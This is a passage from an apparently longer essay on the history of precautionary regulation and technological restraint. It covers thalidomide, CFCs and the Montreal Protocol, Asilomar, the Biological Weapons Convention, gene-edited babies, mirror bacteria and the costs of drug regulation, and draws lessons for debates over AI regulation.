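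The 17 American cases exposed a gap in that law, which barely controlled experimental drugs. The company sent more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors while its application was pending. The doctors gave them to some 20,000 patients, often without saying that the drug was experimental. Some of the 17 mothers got thalidomide this way, and others got it abroad.

### What the 1962 amendments required

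Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a bill to curb drug prices, and it was going nowhere until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October, without the price controls. They made several changes:

- A drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it, so silence from the agency now meant no.
- Manufacturers had to show that a drug worked, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies, as well as that it was safe.
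- Researchers had to obtain patients' informed consent to experimental drugs, with some exceptions, and the FDA gained control over trials.
- Companies had to report side effects after approval, follow manufacturing standards and mention side effects in advertisements to doctors.

The first change put the burden of proof on the company, which had previously shared it with the FDA. Before 1962 companies had to submit evidence, but The Independent describes the agency's task as proving a drug unsafe rather than safe, and a drug could be approved by default if an overworked reviewer failed to make that case. With this change, Congress adopted something close to the strong precautionary principle for medicines.

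The amendments' most famous requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. Ending automatic approval and controlling experimental supplies addressed the disaster's causes more directly. Routine tests on pregnant animals came from FDA guidelines in 1966. Vioxx later passed the whole procedure, so Eguiluz and colleagues go too far when they write that the amendments ensured such a disaster would not happen again. The amendments also made new drugs slower and more expensive to develop.

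Regulators can later approve a drug they once refused. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had earlier developed leaded petrol, led the search for a safer refrigerant and chose chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which are neither flammable nor toxic to people. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents.

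CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything, which also means that they stay in the air for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that they would eventually drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then attack ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

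Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, transfers it to a free oxygen atom, and is left unchanged. It can repeat this cycle many thousands of times before another reaction removes it, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone.

Manufacturers replied that this was an untested hypothesis and that governments should wait for measurements. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a danger to health. Asking for evidence was reasonable, since nobody had yet detected any ozone loss, but CFCs released during the wait would go on destroying ozone long after the evidence was found. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while other uses kept growing.

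In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent. Nobody had predicted this, and even the people who had warned about CFCs had underestimated the danger. The models of the time forecast a gradual loss of a few per cent because they left out the clouds that form in the very cold air over Antarctica and make the chlorine from CFCs far more destructive.

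Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two weeks before scientists announced aircraft measurements that firmly tied the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence improved, and industrial countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply and received money to convert their factories. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026 governments agreed on another 695 million dollars for poorer countries over three years, about half of it left over from earlier contributions.

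### Simulating the world without the treaty

To estimate what the treaty achieved, researchers run a computer model of the atmosphere twice. The model divides the air into a grid of boxes and calculates the winds, temperatures, sunlight and chemical reactions in each box in short time steps. One run uses the emissions the treaty permits. In the other, called the "world avoided", there is no treaty and emissions keep growing, commonly by 3 per cent a year. Everything else starts out the same, so the difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the treaty.

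To estimate how ozone loss would affect health, researchers calculate how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, giving more weight to the wavelengths that do the most damage. They then estimate the extra cases of disease from what is known about disease at different levels of exposure.

In simulations of a world without the Montreal Protocol, the ozone layer collapses around the middle of this century. By 2070, the midday summer ultraviolet index in Washington or Los Angeles is at least 30, according to National Geographic's *Without the Ozone Treaty You’d Get Sunburned in 5 Minutes*. Anything above 11 counts as extreme. *The Montreal Protocol and Human Health* (2015), a booklet from the United Nations Environment Programme, estimates that the treaty will prevent at least 100 million cases of skin cancer worldwide by 2100.

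A 2021 study estimated a much larger figure for the United States alone. UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, reports that the treaty prevents 443 million skin cancers, 63 million cataracts and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among people born there between 1890 and 2100. That is about one death for every 190 cancers, since most skin cancers are curable. The US Environmental Protection Agency had earlier estimated that the treaty would prevent 280 million cancers and 1.5 million deaths, according to National Geographic.

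The American figure can exceed the world figure partly because the two cover different periods. UNEP's count ends in 2100, while the American study follows people born as late as 2100 through their whole lives, so it includes decades after 2100 when the simulated damage is worst. Readers who see only the totals could easily mistake this difference in periods for a disagreement about the science.

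CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and strong ultraviolet light stunts plants, which then absorb less carbon dioxide. The atmospheric scientist Paul Young and his colleagues simulated both effects with and without the treaty. Young told Eos that by about 2100 plants took up only 15 per cent as much carbon without the treaty as with it. They estimated the extra warming by then at about 2.5 °C, roughly 1.7 °C from the CFCs themselves and 0.8 °C from the damage to plants. The effect on plants is less certain, because researchers have tested few species under such intense radiation.

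The modellers' largest estimates depend heavily on the assumption that emissions would have kept growing steadily. At 3 per cent a year from 1987, emissions in 2050 would be more than six times their starting level (1.03^63 ≈ 6.4). It is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for sixty years while the ozone layer collapsed. A more plausible alternative is a weaker treaty, or one signed ten years later, and the Montreal Protocol prevented less harm when compared with that. The largest estimates are best read as the size of the danger, and the treaty averted a large but unknown share of it.

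A more modest comparison relies less on distant projections. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles in September. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10 to 20 per cent) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA (2026). This difference understates the treaty's effect, because without the treaty the chemicals would not have peaked in 2000.

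### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the excess of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has shrunk by about a third since 2000. The core report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

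The ozone hole's size in any one year is poor evidence of recovery or failure. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the change to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air and let the chlorine destroy more ozone.

A more serious problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), which reports their results, this use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes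 by 7 years (range 6 to 11).

### Would companies have stopped anyway?

Opponents of regulation can argue that customers and courts would have dealt with both hazards, and for thalidomide this is partly true. Grünenthal withdrew the drug soon after Lenz raised the alarm and the press reported it, and no company would have kept selling it to pregnant women for long. But thousands of babies had already been injured, most of them in West Germany and Britain, which had markets, newspapers and courts. Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks in 1970, and the main British settlement came in 1973.

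Stricter liability laws might have made companies more careful, but the threat of a lawsuit works best against harms that a company expects and a victim can prove. Thalidomide's injuries were unusual, which helped Lenz identify the cause. If a drug had slightly raised the rate of a common birth defect, doctors might not have noticed, and victims might not have been able to prove in court that the drug harmed them.

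For CFCs the objection is much weaker. A person with skin cancer cannot show whose gas caused it or when that gas was released. Someone who gives up a cheap refrigerator bears all the inconvenience but gets only a tiny share of the benefit of the ozone saved. Some customers did stop buying CFC spray cans, and US sales were already falling before the ban. World production of the main CFCs dipped in the late 1970s but rose again in the 1980s, because the uses in cooling, foams and solvents were growing and few buyers thought about those uses.

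DuPont looked for CFC substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. It resumed the work when an international limit began to look likely. Several of the substitutes often credited with the treaty's success became available because companies expected a treaty.

The treaty also suited DuPont, which was well placed to sell replacements for CFCs. At most about two dozen companies made most of the world's supply, so governments knew whom to regulate. Restricting thalidomide was easier because doctors had other sedatives. Even so, some patients presumably died of barbiturate overdoses who would have survived if they had taken thalidomide instead. A hazard with thousands of producers and no tolerable substitute would be much harder to regulate.

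### What the cases support

Thalidomide and CFCs both entered the market as safer versions of something dangerous, but they support different kinds of rule. Better testing before sale could have caught thalidomide, whereas no sensible test in 1930 would have caught CFCs, since the relevant chemistry was unknown and every comparison with ammonia favoured them. Forbidding CFCs until someone proved them harmless to the whole planet would have kept the leaking refrigerators in people's kitchens. Continued research after the product had succeeded helped, as did governments' willingness to then act before the proof was complete. The main replacements for CFCs turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to reduce those too.

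Advocates of AI regulation now use such cases much as Andreessen uses vaccines. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide and aviation to defend the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for AI in fields such as employment, health care and education. They say that regulation contributed to the great improvement in air safety. It surely did, but so did better engines, radar and flight simulators, and they do not try to separate the effects.

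They also attribute failed regulation to bad design and count only responsible innovation as innovation. No example could then count against their claim that regulation and innovation advance together, because they could dismiss any harmful rule as badly designed and any harmful product as not an innovation.

The thalidomide and ozone cases refute the idea that caution always causes more deaths than it prevents. They cannot show how often caution does more good than harm, since people cite them because they turned out well. To use these cases in support of the AI Act, its defenders would need to show that its requirements work like the ones that succeeded. The best example may be the Act's regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under official supervision before release and the authorities can halt a test that proves dangerous. American regulators had no such power over the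 thalidomide tablets sent to a thousand doctors.

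## Technologies that were delayed or never built

Some advocates of fast development say that restraint sacrifices benefits and is also impossible, because somebody will always build a technology that is useful enough. If they are right, it hardly matters whether past progress justifies a new risk, since people will run the risk anyway.

The boldest recent argument that technology can be delayed but not stopped comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate every job. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers slow the water, but it still reaches the bottom. They point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman, neither aware of the other, found the same way to smelt aluminium. This shows that stopping one inventor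 achieves little, but because nobody was trying to stop aluminium, it doesn't show that stopping every inventor is impossible.

They also give examples of failed attempts to control or stop a technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers, but Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classified strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in the 1810s, but Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death and the machines spread.

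Printing presses and power looms made money for their owners almost at once, and the British government sided with the loom owners. Elsewhere, opposition could still cause long delays. The first Ottoman press for Turkish books opened in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, though historians disagree about how much official bans contributed to that delay.

Barnett and his co-authors accept that countries have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas could replace it. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which several countries built despite efforts to stop them. They call human cloning an apparent counterexample, but argue that one generation is too short to judge, because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

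Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that no evidence could count against this theory. If people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can say that it was never decisive, or that somebody will build it later. Both sides have commercial interests, since Drago runs a technology company and the Mechanize essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs. Barnett and his co-authors accept that delay and regulation may be possible. This is a large concession, because a delay may be all that safety requires.

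### Maas's list

Matthijs Maas, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, collected cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology, a project he describes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). By his count, he found about 160 candidates, many of which he said needed much more analysis. They include decisions that countries made alone or together and restrictions that outsiders imposed. He also rated how strong each restraint was and how far it might apply to AI, and called the ratings subjective.

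Some of the cases involve weapons of obvious military interest. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas finds that the motives included fear of the risks, treaty commitments, expense, diplomatic bargaining and feuds between government departments. In a civilian case, English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

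Several entries are not really examples of restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle until 1733 because nobody had thought of it. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, finds this explanation far too weak and points to poor batteries; battery energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another entry, Project West Ford, was an American plan to bounce radio signals off millions of copper needles in orbit. The Air Force launched the needles in 1963, then lost interest as communications satellites improved.

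Checking will therefore shorten the list, but Maas has a good reason to think the list also leaves cases out. Few historians study cancelled plans, and people who do hear of them tend to assume they would never have worked. The list is enough to refute the claim that governments always build whatever would give them an advantage. We can't use it to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because that would also require a count of the failures. Maas concludes only that people should be somewhat less pessimistic about restraint. He does not think that history offers a reliable plan for restraining AI or shows that restraining it would be wise.

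### Resisted temptations

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This should exclude technologies that were too expensive or didn't work.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, fracking and geoengineering. Grace argues that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If a drug that valuable could be delayed for eleven years without opposition, deliberate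 opposition might well delay other technologies for longer. Grace doesn't claim that all this caution was wise. Her examples include an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Her colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The geoengineering study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), is about spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. No country has tried this, although Heninger estimates that it would directly cost 1 to 10 billion dollars a year and bring the world benefits of 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

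The restraint on solar geoengineering works mainly by preventing research. Until 2006 scientists published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than fifty. Outdoor experiments remained blocked, and the two that researchers tried to run after 2010 never took place. Governments will not use the method without such tests, and campaigners oppose the tests partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe. This restraint may not last, since a British government agency announced in 2025 that it would fund small outdoor experiments.

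The temptation was also smaller than the trillions suggest. Heninger estimates that a large country's net benefit would be about 10 billion dollars a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, considers this the main reason to doubt that the studies show strong resistance to temptation. Similarly, earlier Covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is not clear that they would have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more.

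### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one species, join it to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and then escape. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), one early experiment increased these fears and encouraged entrepreneurs, so there was already some commercial incentive to continue the work.

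In July 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the danger. Two of the scientists most involved recall in Berg and Singer (1995), *The recombinant DNA controversy*, that many researchers were dismayed but that all of them complied. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels:

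| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into bacteria | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from a mammal or an animal virus into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria |
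| High | Work that might create a severe danger to health or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

The most original idea was to breed weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. Participants agreed to put off a few experiments, including those with genes from highly dangerous germs or genes for toxins. They also agreed to keep reviewing the rules, which they expected to change as they learned more.

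The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. They bound only the researchers it funded, though other federal agencies adopted them and most companies followed them voluntarily. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how officials then relaxed the rules. By 1978 they had decided that the first version was needlessly strict. In 1980 they lowered the precautions for many experiments with a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in 1981 they exempted work with that strain.

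Researchers kept to the Asilomar restrictions partly because they had to give up little. The full pause lasted about seven months. The researchers also belonged to a small profession that depended on the same few funders, and they had reason to fear stricter limits. In 1977 Congress was considering bills that ranged from licensing to a complete moratorium, though none passed.

Berg and Singer conclude that the people who had seen no danger were right. Scientists had by then carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Their conclusion is persuasive because both had helped lead the campaign for caution. The rules also made research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce human insulin had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England.

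Scientists could reach this verdict only because officials had relaxed the rules. Someone in 1975 might have seen a 10 per cent chance that ordinary gene-splicing was dangerous. As long as strict precautions prevented any accident, a quiet year would be equally likely whether or not the danger was real, so the estimate should stay at 10 per cent. If officials then lifted the precautions, and a real danger had a 90 per cent chance of showing itself within a decade, ten quiet years should lower the estimate to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1 per cent. This reasoning applies only to the experiments that became routine. It is much less reassuring about toxin genes and highly dangerous germs, which laboratories still handled with care.

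### The Biological Weapons Convention

In June 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop weapons. It decided that a ban was unnecessary because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited such work, but Soviet scientists were doing it despite the convention.

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme unconditionally in 1969, and the Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the Soviet programme the largest and most sophisticated ever, and notes that its massive expansion began at the time of the signing. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, writes in *Biohazard* that its main organisation, Biopreparat, had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. *The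 Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, explains that both countries had improved their germs by selective breeding before the treaty. Biopreparat added genetic engineering. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the programme continued into the 1990s.

The convention had no inspectors, so neither side could check what the other was doing. American intelligence agencies made this worse by spreading false stories that the United States was still making biological weapons. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas think these stories may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). If so, Soviet leaders broke the treaty partly because they believed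 the Americans were already breaking it.

American restraint on biological weapons lasted, but it required fairly little sacrifice. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and many of its officers doubted that biological weapons were much use on a battlefield. It also had good reason not to perfect a weapon that poorer enemies could copy.

Nobody knows whether the convention prevented a disaster. No country has used biological weapons on a large scale since 1972, but none had done so between 1945 and 1972 either. The treaty may have kept dozens of governments from starting programmes, or few of them may have been interested. It arguably even did harm, by giving the countries that obeyed it a false sense of security and the Soviet Union a reason to hide its accidents. To choose between these accounts, we would need to know what governments would have done without the treaty,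 which even they may not know.

Member states are still trying to fix the treaty's main weakness. A working group has been discussing seven subjects, including compliance and verification, since the 2022 review conference (CBW Events, 2026). *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that the group's August session ended with a brief procedural report and a draft still under revision, with one session left.

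### Edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so any resulting child can pass the change on. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists would not consider it "without absolute assurance of complete safety". That requirement is an extreme form of the strong precautionary principle, since nobody could give such an assurance about any medical treatment.

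In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited two embryos, which became twin girls, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. Sperm washing can prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child, so the editing had exposed the girls to risk for very little benefit. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that gives resistance. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

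In the six years after the third birth, nobody publicly reported another. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and no country expressly allowed it. Grace considers this a notable example of restraint because countries held back without explicitly coordinating, even though the technology might have made them more competitive.

Barnett and his co-authors' argument about cloning also applies to embryo editing. A government that edited embryos for intelligence or health would wait at least twenty years for any economic return. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease. Few people therefore have a strong reason to break the rules, though this may change. In 2025 investors put about $30 million into an American company that hopes to show that embryo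 editing can be safe.

Three gene-edited children are far too few to show what wider use would have done. Some harms might appear only in middle age or in the next generation, and Chinese authorities have released little about the children's health. The bans may have saved some families from serious injury, or prevented some from having healthy children. Probably few families have been affected either way so far, since editing was unreliable and embryo testing served most of the same purpose.

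### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations could probably not attack it either.

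In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause disease in people, animals and plants. Several of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A mirror bacterium couldn't digest most ordinary food, but the scientists argue that some nutrients have no handedness, and that an organism with no predators might spread even on a poor diet.

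Nobody can create mirror life yet. *Mirror Life*, a January 2025 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, cites scientists who thought it was more than ten years away. The scientists who warned of its dangers do not believe that anyone is now trying to create it. Nearly 100 experts signed a statement in February 2025 against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium (ECOticias reports both). Neither is legally binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and research funders, and leaving regulation of the key technologies until after further discussion.

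Scientists have so far refrained from building mirror cells, but this is a weak test of restraint because the work is so difficult. Individual mirror molecules may make good drugs because they last longer in the body, and few scientists want to ban them. Research on those drugs also produces some of the parts that a mirror cell would need. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board said that the ability to create mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus. Building a mirror cell will become easier and more tempting, even if nobody intends to do it.

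If no one builds mirror bacteria, no one will ever learn for certain whether they would have caused a catastrophe. Researchers could improve their estimate of the risk by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But officials can't relax the rules one laboratory at a time, as they did after Asilomar, because a single escape might be irreversible. If there has been no accident by 2060, that won't show whether the warning was a false alarm or prevented a catastrophe.

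### Where restraint lasted

Restraint lasted mostly where people gave up little. The United States under Nixon kept its nuclear weapons, couples could test their embryos, and drug companies can use mirror molecules without mirror cells. This supports what Barnett and his co-authors say about substitutes. It also means inventing a safer alternative may do more than a ban to stop a dangerous technology.

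The Soviet Union had little to lose by giving up germ weapons, but it kept developing them because its leaders distrusted the other side and nobody could inspect. Such weapons are easy to hide, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for bombs. He Jiankui, by contrast, wanted to be famous for creating gene-edited babies, so he could hardly have kept them secret.

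Restraint also came more easily when a small profession acted early. Its members shared funders and journals and cared about one another's opinion, so disapproval could be enough to stop most of them. Such restraint is fragile because it depends on a few people, as Crutzen showed when he broke the taboo on geoengineering. Maas adds that restraint is easier if a technology takes a long time to build and earns nothing until it is finished, if one institution controls it, or if the public dislikes it. He thinks these conditions are weak or missing for AI.

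How widely a restriction must be obeyed depends on the type of danger. Korzekwa points out that with most past technologies the risk grew with the amount built, so two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one. Rules that stopped nine out of ten builders would therefore have prevented most of the harm. But with a bacterium that multiplies and spreads by itself, the one remaining builder could cause nearly all of the harm.

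## What caution has cost

The American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, one of Grace's examples of restraint, caused deaths only if researchers would otherwise have found a vaccine. They might not have, since there was still no licensed vaccine many years after the ban ended. Most claims that caution kills have the same difficulty. The deaths are real, but anyone making the claim has to show that less caution would have prevented them.

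### Two ways to be wrong

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can reject or delay one that works. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. Demanding more evidence before approval makes the first error rarer, but it also keeps good drugs from patients for longer.

The victims of the first error are much easier to find. Someone injured by a drug can testify before Congress, but someone who died in 1970 for lack of a drug on sale in Britain probably never knew that it existed. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the 1970s, said that his staff could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, compares this with how people spend almost any sum to rescue a trapped miner but little on making mines safer, so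 the bias does not always favour caution.

People with AIDS were an exception because they knew that they were dying and which drugs were in trials. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters besieged the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency soon let more patients take them.

A regulator who wants to lose as few lives as possible can weigh the two errors with a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a drug is harmful, H the number of people it will kill if it is, and B the number it will save if it is not. Approving the drug has an expected loss of pH, and withholding it has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Approval is the better choice when

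p < B/(B + H).

Suppose one more trial would take a year and show whether a drug is good or bad. In that year a good drug would save 1,000 people and a bad one would kill 3,000, so the regulator should wait if the probability that the drug is bad, p, is above 1,000/4,000, or 25 per cent. If p is 20 per cent, approving the drug at once saves 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 lives on average. If p is 30 per cent, it loses 200 lives on average.

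Hindsight makes decisions to delay a drug look worse than they were. Waiting is right when there is a 30 per cent chance that the drug is bad, but in seven cases out of ten the drug will turn out to be good, and critics will be able to say truthfully that 1,000 people died during the delay. Even a long list of such cases does not show that the regulator's threshold was too strict.

### Peltzman's study

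In 1973 the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the whole effect of the 1962 drug amendments, which made companies prove that new drugs worked. By then, paperwork had grown and new drugs had become rarer. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas count 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) in the United States in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71.

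Peltzman built a statistical model in which companies introduced more drugs when demand for medicine grew. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to forecast how many new drugs there would have been without the amendments, and attributed the difference between the forecast and the actual number to the amendments. He estimated that they reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

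That would have helped patients if the missing 25 drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors gained experience with it. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later. Expert ratings also suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He concluded that patients saved about $100 million a year by not buying useless drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

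He was much more speculative about safety. He thought the amendments had so far neither prevented a major disaster nor blocked an extraordinary advance, but that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster progress.

### What else changed after 1962

The main weakness in Peltzman's method is that the gap between forecast and reality includes the effects of everything that changed after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues list other possible causes. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in toxicology had made testing more thorough and expensive, and companies might have adopted the new tests anyway to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing",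 the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen.

The FDA said the decline was an illusion, because the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. But most academic lists of important drugs showed a fall, as did at least one of the FDA's own. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, made a better point when he criticized using sales to measure a drug's value. Doctors choose drugs but patients pay for them, and doctors got much of their information from the manufacturers. A useless drug could therefore keep selling for years, and Peltzman's test would have missed it.

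Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, where companies had access to the same science and the thalidomide disaster had also occurred. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, American regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes raised it by at least as much. Britain introduced its own, milder review in 1963, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation. Grabowski and Vernon add in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that the higher costs helped to concentrate innovation in large multinational companies.

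### The drug lag

Nelson repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, could do so. He compared the drugs that reached the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States lagged well behind, a gap that became known as the drug lag. British doctors considered many of the missing drugs important, while most American doctors had never heard of them.

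The worst gap was in heart drugs. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972, largely because one official distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already. In 1973 the agency told the Senate that Americans were missing nothing significant. A year later the head of its drug bureau withdrew that statement and said the law's standards made some lag inevitable.

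The best-known example of the drug lag was practolol, a beta-blocker, which slows the heart. Some patients with asthma could tolerate it better than the beta-blocker on sale in the United States. But the drug that American caution kept out was dangerous. It later turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

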